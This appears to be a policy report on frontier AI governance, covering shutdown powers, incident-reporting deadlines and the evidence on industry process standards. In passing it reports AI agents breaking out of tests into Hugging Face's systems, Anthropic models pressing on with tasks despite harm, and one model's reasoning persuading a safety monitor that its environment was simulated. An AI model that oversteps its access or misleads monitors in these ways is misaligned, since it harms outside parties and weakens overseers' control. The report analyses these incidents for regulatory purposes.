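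Two American proposals would let the government order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In November a panel appointed by California's governor proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and would need what Random Lengths News calls "verified risk-containment protocols".

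The argument for letting officials order a shutdown is that a company losing money every hour its model is offline has a reason to delay. But officials may act on poor information or for political reasons. An order that expires after a few days unless a court renews it would limit that danger. Security remains just as important, because no order can recall a model that someone has stolen or published.

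### Notice and the word "discover"

Existing and proposed rules set very different deadlines. The last column shows when notice of the Australian breach would have been due if each deadline had been counted from 12 August. These dates are only illustrative, because most of the rules would not have covered that breach.

| Rule | Deadline | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 13 August |
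| California panel's proposal, November 2026 | 48 hours | 14 August |
| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 14 August |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| EU Code, death of a person | 10 days | 22 August |
| EU Code, other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 27 August |
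| California SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 27 August |

OpenAI's notice, emailed on 10 September, would have missed every deadline. But SB 53 counts from "discovering" an incident, and a company can argue that it has not discovered one until it has confirmed the facts. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If discovery occurs only when that work ends, the email could have met even the 24-hour deadline.

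The EU Code is somewhat clearer, since its reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The best wording was in the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, which also started the period when a developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A common standard should adopt that test and treat the company as knowing whatever any employee or contractor on duty knows.

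An early reporting deadline will produce some false alarms and wrong explanations. The EU Code deals with this through a short first report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A first report needs only a few lines on what the company suspects, who may be affected and what it has stopped.

Any deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. The standard should therefore require companies to search their records within, say, seven days of every high-risk test. Software can do most of the searching, but it can miss cases. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case because it left out a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts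 and found no further cases as severe.

A short deadline changes little if the law covers hardly any incidents. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a loss of control or the theft of model weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. As Booth reported, neither California's law nor New York's obliged OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, said that under such laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". The Kill Switch bill's reporting duty excludes events during structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face case began, even though the two representatives who introduced the bill cited that case as an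 example of the danger. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in.

The California panel recommended widening the range of reportable incidents as well as shortening the deadline. The wider range matters more. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses within 48 hours, a regulator would have heard about the 27 June alert by 29 June, 12 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The regulator might still have missed its importance, as OpenAI's own staff did.

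### Australia's Rapid Review

The Australian government responded to the Medicare breach with a Rapid Review across its agencies, and on 10 November it published and accepted the review's 18 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the ones that bear most on reporting. They ask the government to:

- consider mandatory reporting, with time limits, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents;
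- explore protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities;
- consider changes to criminal law for cases of serious misconduct.

The words "consider" and "explore" leave the deadlines and definitions open, so the law Australia now plans will have to set them. The second and third recommendations are also in tension. A company that fears prosecution will let its lawyers rewrite every report. That fear is realistic, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. But full immunity would let a reckless company escape the consequences by confessing.

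Australia has "limited use" protections that restrict how authorities can use some voluntary disclosures in enforcement. A frontier standard could similarly protect the contents of a report, but only if the report is honest and made promptly. Authorities could still act on evidence they find elsewhere.

### Working with outsiders when prevention has failed

Once a model has reached someone else's systems, the developer can't contain the damage alone. Hugging Face's records included the address of an OpenAI system, while OpenAI had records of the agents' activity on its own side. Neither company could reconstruct the attack without the other. Hugging Face also tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model on its own machines.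 OpenAI gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted defenders only after the two companies had connected the cases (OpenAI, 2026).

Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that critical conversations may take place for the first time during a crisis. He proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans, and the scenarios would be updated after drills and real incidents. He cites similar arrangements in other fields, such as the time limits for reporting disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations.

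Companies have reasons to resist plans with firm triggers, which limit their freedom later and mostly benefit other people. They could also file impressive plans that they never intend to carry out. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, though, and the parties would argue over whether the trigger had been met.

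A standard should start by requiring each developer to keep a tested list of emergency contacts at its cloud providers, major customers and the relevant government bodies, and to arrange in advance how a victim's investigators can get access to capable models. Governments need a mailbox that someone monitors day and night. A joint drill each year would show whether these arrangements work.

### Finding the cause and checking the correction

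OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the routes its staff knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. The deeper fault was that no rule required anyone to stop the tests or tell senior staff what the agents were doing. OpenAI has since announced a protocol with severity levels that trigger escalation, a list of the teams that must take part, and clearer authority to pause activity and approve a restart. These are the right corrections, but the company was still developing the levels when it published its report. A standard could set one of them by requiring that a test stop after any unapproved outside connection and that only a named officer be able to restart it.

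The first explanation of an incident is often wrong. In July Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. Further experiments suggested the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. The company admitted it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

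The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Sealing the test environment fixes an operational failure, but a reckless model may still do harm wherever another safeguard fails. Investigators should therefore label an early explanation as provisional and set a date for reviewing it.

Anthropic's follow-up also shows why someone has to test each correction. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. Another new set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the case that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. In a simulated version of such a task, the model from that case took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. That is a real improvement, but nobody should mark the problem as solved. (Anthropic is also unsure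 how well the simulation predicts behaviour in the real world.)

A company should close a corrective action only after the fix has passed such a test, and should repeat the test on its next model. The challenge function should decide when to close the action, because the team that built the fix will want to move on.

### Revising the rules without weakening them

A developer should review its safety framework every year, and also after any serious incident or unexpected jump in a model's abilities. The common standard needs a yearly review too, at least of its technical parts. Companies should supply evidence and comments, but people who don't work for them should decide on any changes to the standard.

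Critics have described several recent changes to company frameworks as weakening. The companies had reasons for them, and some of the reasons are respectable.

| Change | Company's reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | The risk would already have changed; OpenAI would confirm this, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival | The least careful developer influences everyone else's safeguards |
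| OpenAI, April 2025: stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its *Preparedness Framework* | Usage rules and investigations of misuse suit this risk better | The risk no longer has a threshold that triggers safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026: dropped its commitment to pause | A careful company that stops alone leaves the lead to careless ones | The company now judges its own argument for going ahead |

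Mengesha notes that Anthropic, too, has allowed for lowering its safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without them. He welcomes the openness of such a conditional rule but calls it a relaxation of commitments.

When a company relaxes a requirement just before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is making a sensible correction or avoiding the requirement. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released the first model under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, criticised the change as a weakening. The narrower rule may have been more realistic. A standard could delay any relaxation for six months, so that it never applies to a model already close to release.

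Reviewers can test whether a change weakens a framework by applying the old and new versions to the same past decisions and incidents. If the new version would allow something that the old one would have stopped, the company should have to call the change a weakening and justify it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment was a weakening by this test, even if it was the right decision. Past cases can't cover abilities that no past model had, so reviewers should add a few hypothetical ones.

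ARI would go further and never allow the floor, its minimum requirements for all developers, to be lowered. This is attractive because developers know more than regulators about which rules are costly, they lobby hardest against those rules, and each relaxation sounds reasonable by itself. New York's experience supports this worry. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said on X that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident, and that the final version did not, after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

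Some requirements will turn out to be useless. A test may become so easy that every model passes, or models may learn to recognise it. Keeping such a test would take specialists away from better ones. Regulators may also hesitate to add requirements if they can never remove them.

It is hard to show that a requirement is useless. Suppose a check has found nothing in 60 releases. By the same arithmetic as for an auditor's sample, the company can be 95% confident only that the check would find a problem in fewer than about 5% of releases. That is not enough to justify dropping a check for a catastrophic risk. Planted faults give better evidence. If an outside assessor hides 30 realistic faults and the check catches none, it is probably not worth keeping in its present form. If it catches 20, and a cheaper check catches the same 20 and five more, the standard should require the cheaper check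 instead.

ARI's rule should therefore apply to the level of protection, not to each requirement. Regulators could replace a requirement after a public trial conducted by someone other than the developers, and the old requirement would stay in force until the trial ended. They could remove one without replacing it only if the trial showed that it caught nothing. This leaves some room for lobbying over the trial's design, but a company would at least have to produce evidence before it got a weaker requirement.

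## Evidence on whether such standards make organisations safer

A company can review every release, keep full records, pass its audits and learn from its incidents, yet still release a model that helps someone start a pandemic. This can happen if nobody knew of the danger or if the company had set itself a lax limit. Certification doesn't rule this out. Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's technical committee on occupational health and safety, says in LRQA's *The Future in Focus* that certification requires a working management system but no particular level of safety.

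Certification can also reduce safety. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how an industry standard can create a "smoke screen". Without a shared standard, careful and careless companies respond differently to public pressure, which helps outsiders tell them apart. Once they all follow the same code, they look alike, and after an accident a careless company can point to the code as proof that it wasn't negligent. If this is right, careless companies benefit most from a process standard, and the public might be safer without one.

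Other industries have used process standards for decades, so researchers have been able to test part of this argument.

### Four standards in other industries

King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, the safety and environmental programme of the main American chemical trade association. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) looked at ISO 9001, the quality standard. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard on which today's ISO 45001 is based.

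| Study | Standard | Sample | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care | 3,606 US chemical facilities of about 1,500 firms, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | Members improved no faster than other firms, and perhaps more slowly |
| Potoski and Prakash | ISO 14001 | About 3,700 US facilities under the Clean Air Act | Time out of compliance with regulations | Certified facilities complied better |
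| Levine and Toffel | ISO 9001 | Nearly 1,000 companies in California | Injury rates and costs, among other things | Injury rates fell slightly; total injury costs did not fall |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | OHSAS 18001 | US workplaces, with certification data for 1995–2016 | Injury and illness cases | 20% fewer cases; 24% fewer that led to a job transfer or restriction |

ISO 9001 had only a slight effect on injuries, which is unsurprising for a standard about quality. Its commercial effects were larger, as companies that adopted it were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection*, which covers 92 countries between 1993 and 2012, also found a small effect on safety. It links 1% more ISO 9001 certificates to a 0.04% lower rate of workplace injury. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling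 the number of certificates would go with an injury rate about 3% lower. National figures can't show that the certified companies were the ones that became safer. However, the link was stronger in countries with weak labour law, so process standards may matter more where the state regulates less.

For frontier AI, these results favour a standard written for severe risks over a general certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001.

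*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) provides one mildly encouraging result for complex organisations. It followed 211 listed American manufacturers that obtained the safety certificate. Their safety improved more than expected, and the gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled (a fault in one part quickly affects the others), as they are at a company that trains frontier models.

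### Who chooses to join

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies can mislead, because safer companies may be more likely to seek certification. A factory that already has few accidents can get a certificate cheaply and has reason to publicise it. This selection effect would give certified factories fewer accidents even if the standard did nothing.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that OHSAS 18001 attracted safer workplaces. To separate this from the effect of the standard, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared changes in each group over time. Suppose a certified factory goes from 50 injuries a year to 32, while its match goes from 50 to 40. Something else, perhaps better machinery across the industry, probably accounts for ten of the 18 fewer injuries at the certified factory. They would attribute only the other eight to the standard,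 a 20% reduction from the 40 injuries expected without it.

The method can't rule out a cause that nobody recorded. If a factory hires a new manager who cares about safety, that manager may both apply for the certificate and reduce accidents in other ways. The sample was also fairly small, at roughly 300 certified cases according to BSI, which sells certification. In some other samples, certified workplaces were already safer before certification and improved no further afterwards. The 20% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for one group of American workplaces, but not a reliable guide to others.

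Potoski and Prakash addressed selection bias by controlling for each facility's compliance history and allowing for the fact that this history may have affected its decision to join ISO 14001. These adjustments matter because the standard is open to any company willing to pay for it, including those with poor records.

In the chemical industry, by contrast, Responsible Care attracted large companies, well-known ones, and ones that polluted more than others of their size and sector. The worst polluters had the most to gain from the protection of a respectable programme. King and Lenox therefore compared how fast companies improved rather than how clean they were, and adjusted for each company's starting point, because plants that pollute more have more easy improvements left to make.

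In the study's main analysis, members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. With controls for all fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this stricter method estimates the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined late or left early. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

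Whether a standard makes companies safer or only attracts those that were already safer matters less to a customer than to a government. A customer choosing between two suppliers can use a certificate as a sign of safety in either case. A government that makes the standard compulsory loses this benefit, because every company then has the certificate. It gets only the effect of the standard itself, partly from companies that would not have chosen to join.

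### When the papers change and the work doesn't

In symbolic adoption, a company takes on the outward form of a standard, such as a written policy, a designated officer and regular reports, without changing how its engineers work. Some companies do this deliberately, and others sincerely believe the policy has solved the problem.

Responsible Care was easy to adopt symbolically. The chemical industry created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no levels of performance. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves once a year and the chief executive signed the result,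 but nobody outside the company had to check it. A member of the industry association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

The programme's supporters expected informal pressure to make members improve. They thought executives would be embarrassed in front of their peers, new values would spread, and leading companies would teach the others what worked. The association held thousands of meetings a year for these purposes, but members did not improve faster than companies outside the programme.

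Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems that any such programme faces. Poor performers join to hide among good ones, members put in less effort once they have joined, and companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. In King and Lenox's account, the chemical companies joined forces because the public distrusted them. This creates a further problem, because an association can deal with distrust by improving the industry's image instead of its plants. AI developers could likewise improve their image instead of their safety practices.

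Toxic emissions across the industry, weighted by how dangerous each chemical was, fell by nearly half over the ten years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to reduce emissions at companies outside it, perhaps by drawing attention to them. A standard might therefore have some effect on developers that refuse to sign it, though this is only one reading of the figures.

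*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified weaknesses in Responsible Care and called for a different approach to regulation. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their results don't apply to the reformed programme.

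### Scoring the AI companies' frameworks

Researchers have so far found it much easier to measure what frontier AI companies promise than what those promises achieve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks receive between 0% (no mention) and 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria are grouped into four dimensions that count equally, but criteria within a dimension have different weights.

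Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it took the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
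| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The governance row has the widest gap between the median and the best provisions. Banking and aviation have long used boards, risk officers and auditors, so most AI companies could copy existing arrangements. In risk analysis, even the combined score is only 39%, probably because nobody yet knows how to do some of the work.

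The governance scores vary a lot from one criterion to the next:

- Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model.
- Eight scored 0% for an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%.
- G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for a management risk committee. No other company scored above 25%.
- OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, each scored 90% for board-level oversight.
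- Seven scored 0% for internal audit, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

Microsoft's scores depended on what its framework said, which may differ from what the company does. It scored 0% for a central risk function (a team that coordinates all the company's work on AI risk) because its framework didn't mention one. It scored 50% for internal audit, the highest of the 12, because the framework said it was subject to the company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. Microsoft would receive the same scores if it had an excellent central risk team that its framework left out and its auditors had never looked at a frontier model.

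These grades assess documents, not conduct or harm. They record whether a promise exists but not whether it is any good, so a company can score well with thresholds that are far too high. In principle, a company at the median could triple its score by copying its rivals' best paragraphs, without changing anything it does. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may be better at governance, or they may find it easy to make promises that they will never have to act on because their models are weaker.

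xAI's record shows how far a document and a company's conduct can differ. Its framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. An early draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking skills. The August version also turned several commitments from "would" into "may".

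A company's conduct can also be better than its written framework. All 12 frameworks scored 0% for a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Less than a year later, Anthropic had given METR the right to publish without a veto, though with some redactions.

The choice of criteria affects the ranking. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this paper (21% to 20%), while an earlier rating by AI Lab Watch, which looked at conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, helped write the G42 framework that came third, as the paper discloses. The scores are for 2025 frameworks, including the version of Anthropic's from before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

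Even so, the scores are useful for finding gaps and for catching a company that weakens its promises. But a regulator can't use them to judge which company is safer. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, yet their agents carried out the best-documented break-ins by AI agents in 2026. A company can therefore have a relatively good framework and still have serious failures. The break-ins don't show that the frameworks were useless, because the two companies also have some of the most capable agents and disclosed more than the law required.

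### What carries over to frontier AI

The studies of older industries can measure the effects of standards because injuries and emissions are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare for this approach. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because they are too rare for researchers to learn much about a company from them.

The problem is much worse for frontier AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer without a standard has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a good standard cuts this by a fifth, to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 company-years of data with the standard, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With ten companies in each group, that would take about 3,500 years.

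Researchers could count near misses and smaller incidents instead. This is the best available option, but a drop in small incidents doesn't guarantee a drop in large ones. A chemical plant can prevent falls and burns without becoming less likely to explode.

An average improvement in safety also matters less when the harm from one failure can outweigh all the other gains. For example, nine developers might each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, while a tenth has a 1 in 100 chance. If a standard cuts the risk by 20% at the nine but the tenth adopts it only symbolically, the total risk falls by less than 2%. A single symbolic adopter could therefore cancel nearly all of the benefit in frontier AI, whereas a few in workplace safety only dilute it.

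Frontier AI also differs in how quickly it changes. By the time researchers had ten years of data on a standard, the models it was written for would be long obsolete. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can rely on doing the same, because some harms could be irreversible, new abilities may arrive before safeguards do, and a model might hide what it can do. Ziosi and colleagues add that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and that the science still hasn't settled.

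The chemical industry also had better measurements than AI does. American plants have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, two years before Responsible Care began, so King and Lenox had a baseline. The government had also ranked the chemicals by danger, setting the spill size that requires emergency action at one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. There is no such scale for the abilities of AI models. States that want to know whether a frontier standard works should start collecting incident data before it takes effect.

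Some of the older evidence probably carries over to frontier AI, because it is about how people and companies behave, not about technology. Executives in any industry are tempted to sign a code and change little, and the temptation grows when nobody checks. The evidence that process standards can fail is therefore easier to apply here than the evidence that they can succeed.

### Sanctions, outside checks and performance tests

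The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, is the main counterexample to Responsible Care. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. He called the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

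King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". A trade association has little wish to punish its own members, and competition law often limits its power to do so. The outsiders need to be informed because they can't punish failures they don't know about. King lists similar features of programmes that work in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business): pressure from government or campaign groups, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules.

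The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging. Like frontier AI, the nuclear industry had few companies, which makes each one easier to watch. But regulation had reduced competition between the utilities, while AI developers compete fiercely. A penalty for an AI company has to outweigh the value of launching first. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation plainly doesn't, but the power to keep a model off the market might.

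ISO 14001 seems to have worked without fines. Potoski and Prakash think that its good name gave companies a reason to join, that outside audits caught those that cut corners on purpose, and that the management system helped those that didn't know the rules. They had no direct evidence for this explanation, but it fits the contrast with Responsible Care, where members graded themselves, though the two programmes also differed in other ways. Prakash and Potoski later found in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that certified companies also polluted less on average, and that the value of the standard's reputation varied from place to place.

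The cost of joining ISO 14001 may also have discouraged companies that weren't serious. Setting up and auditing the system cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. That is too little to deter a frontier developer, so a frontier standard would have to rely on the audits to screen out companies that aren't serious.

But the value of an outside audit depends on what it checks. Anthropic's 2025 framework scored 75% for external review because it committed the company to a third-party check about once a year, but it limited that check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Critics of process standards fear this kind of audit, which assesses whether a company complies with its procedures but not whether those procedures are adequate.

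The best reply to those critics is to pair process rules with performance tests. The ISO 14001 result already depends on such a pairing, because the facilities in the study were subject to the Clean Air Act and the management system helped companies meet its requirements. The study is therefore evidence for a process standard combined with outside limits, and provides little evidence about a process standard on its own. Responsible Care's pollution code would have been much harder to satisfy through paperwork alone if it had also required, say, a 10% cut in toxic emissions each year.

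Nobody can yet write a test that shows a frontier AI model is safe overall, but drafters can test whether particular safeguards and procedures do what the company relies on them to do. The numbers below are only examples.

| Process rule | Performance test to pair with it |
|---|---|
| The company reviews its misuse filters before each release | Outside attackers with 200 hours and normal user access fail to get dangerous biological instructions |
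| The company monitors AI agents in internal use | The monitor stops at least 98 of 100 harmful actions that outsiders have planted |
| The company has a shutdown procedure | In an unannounced drill, staff stop every copy of a model within four hours |
| The company protects its model weights | A hired team of hackers fails to reach them in six weeks |

The test identifies companies whose procedures exist only on paper. Some dangers fall outside the test, but the process rule catches them because an independent reviewer must examine the whole case and can object to a release even when every test result is good.

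Companies will train their models and staff to pass fixed tests, models may detect the tests, and companies can use a pass, like a certificate, to deflect scrutiny. The people who set the tests should therefore keep some of them secret and replace them often. A failed test should block the release, and companies that pass should still have to go through the review.

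## Should a small group of like-minded states set a common standard?

Process standards seem to work best when outsiders check compliance and can punish violations, and states can impose heavier penalties than anyone else. States could each write their own rules, as several have begun to do, agree on a common standard within a small group, or wait for a worldwide agreement. In 2024 the policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* made a case for letting a small group of allies write some of the standards for frontier AI.

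### The 2024 proposal

The brief judges possible groups by their responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. A responsive group writes standards fast enough to keep up with AI and revises them when the technology changes. A legitimate group has people's trust, which requires a broad range of participants, protection against capture by industry, and endorsement by all the relevant countries. A group with expertise can write rules that are feasible and specific enough for an assessor to check objectively. These aims conflict because each added participant tends to slow the work.

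The smallest change from 2024 practice would be to work through the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, where the AI safety institutes could advise their national delegations. The most ambitious option would be for the institutes to write standards themselves, in a group of the original signatories of the 2024 summit's Seoul Declaration. The signatories are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The remaining option is for the United States to negotiate with China, with or without the other signatories.

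| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Process and management; testing and performance |
| United States and China, with or without the others | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management |
| ISO and IEC membership | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interfaces |

The Seoul group rates low on legitimacy because its members are mainly rich countries and because China and the established standards bodies might reject its standard. Talks between the United States and China would probably be private and exclude industry, civil society and most other countries. But other countries would likely copy a standard that both of the largest AI powers supported.

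The brief doesn't add up its ratings, but if "high" counts as 3, "medium" as 2 and "low" as 1, the Seoul group and the group with China tie at 7, and the ISO membership scores 5. These totals give no reason to prefer the Seoul group to the group with China. That preference has to come from giving speed more weight, or from the kind of standard each group is supposed to suit. The ratings are also one policy brief's judgements, not measurements.

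The brief recommends using all three groups at once, with the institutes taking part in each to keep the results consistent. The Seoul group could later submit its standards to the ISO and IEC committee. Other countries might also adopt the standards because they respect the institutes, especially if the standards were already binding in the member states.

### Values and tolerance of risk

According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, process standards suit the Seoul group because they reflect a group's values and appetite for risk. Though a rule about meetings and records looks politically neutral, someone drafting a process standard has to decide how much added pandemic risk is acceptable, whether a board may overrule a safety objection, and what the public may read. States that weigh safety, civil liberties and commercial freedom in similar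 ways can settle such questions sooner. The brief's example for this group is a set of safety thresholds for frontier models.

However, the brief also finds process standards suitable for the group that includes China, whose government has very different values from most of the others. It gives the example of a plan for responding to and recovering from incidents, which could build trust and give both countries a minimum level of safety. If rivals can agree on a process standard, states don't need shared values to set one.

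This does weaken the claim as the brief puts it, but the two examples suggest a better version. A safety threshold expresses how much danger a government will accept. An incident plan mostly settles who calls whom, how soon, and with what information, and a government can want that whatever its politics. Most process standards contain both kinds of rule:

- Risk criteria, conditions for stopping a release, public disclosure and protection for whistleblowers all depend on values or tolerance of risk.
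- Definitions of an incident, shutdown drills, evaluation logs and security for model weights depend on them much less.

Only the rules in the first group need like-minded states. The members of ISO and IEC agreed on ISO/IEC 42001 despite their political differences, partly because it leaves the risk criteria to each company.

### A two-state example

A small group of states might agree on a standard because it can move quickly and its members share values, but that doesn't explain why a member would keep to the standard while other states attract developers with looser rules.

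Suppose two states host frontier developers, and each chooses strict or lax rules. If both are strict, each gets a benefit of 3. If both are lax, each gets 1, because both suffer from a dangerous race. If only one is lax, it attracts the other's developers and gets 4. The strict state gets 0, because it bears the burden of its rules and still faces the danger from the other state.

| A state's choice | If the other state is strict | If the other state is lax |
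|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0 |
| Lax, with no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Lax, when strict states impose a penalty of 2 | 2 | 1 |

Without a penalty, each state does better by being lax, whatever the other does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is strict, and 1 instead of 0 if the other is lax. Both are therefore lax and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were strict.

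Now suppose strict states can impose a penalty of 2 on lax ones. A lax state facing a strict one gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by being strict too. Being strict is now the best reply to a strict partner. But if the partner is lax, nobody imposes the penalty, and a state still gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. The penalty therefore creates a second stable outcome, in which both states are strict, but which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

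If a state thinks its partner will be strict with probability *p*, strict rules give it 3*p* on average, and lax rules give it 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Strict rules are therefore better when *p* is above one half. For a penalty of any size *c*, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/*c*. A penalty of 1 or less achieves nothing, and a penalty of 5 makes strict rules better once *p* exceeds one fifth.

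This is the best argument for starting with a small, committed group. States with strict laws that they can't easily repeal give others a reason to expect strictness. The formula also applies to a state that deals equally with many others, if *p* is the share of them that are strict. With a penalty of 2, half of its partners must be strict before it wants to join them. A small group can't reach that share, so it needs a bigger penalty, which requires controlling a large market or something else outsiders badly want.

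The example assumes that states can tell who is strict, but a government can pass a strict law and never enforce it. It also assumes that imposing the penalty doesn't hurt the strict state, which is unlikely if it means keeping a popular product away from voters. If imposing it lowered the strict state's payoff by 1 each time, *p* would have to exceed two thirds instead of one half.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a penalty that could be large enough. Under his scheme, a state could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He points out that only one to three companies worldwide do many of the steps in making these chips, so the supply is easier to control than nuclear material. But American companies design most of the chips, so the scheme would need American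 support.

The United States already restricts chip exports, though for other reasons. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, it announced new licence requirements in November 2026 on chip exports for data centre operators in five countries, to keep computing power away from China. One of the five is Singapore, a member of the Seoul group.

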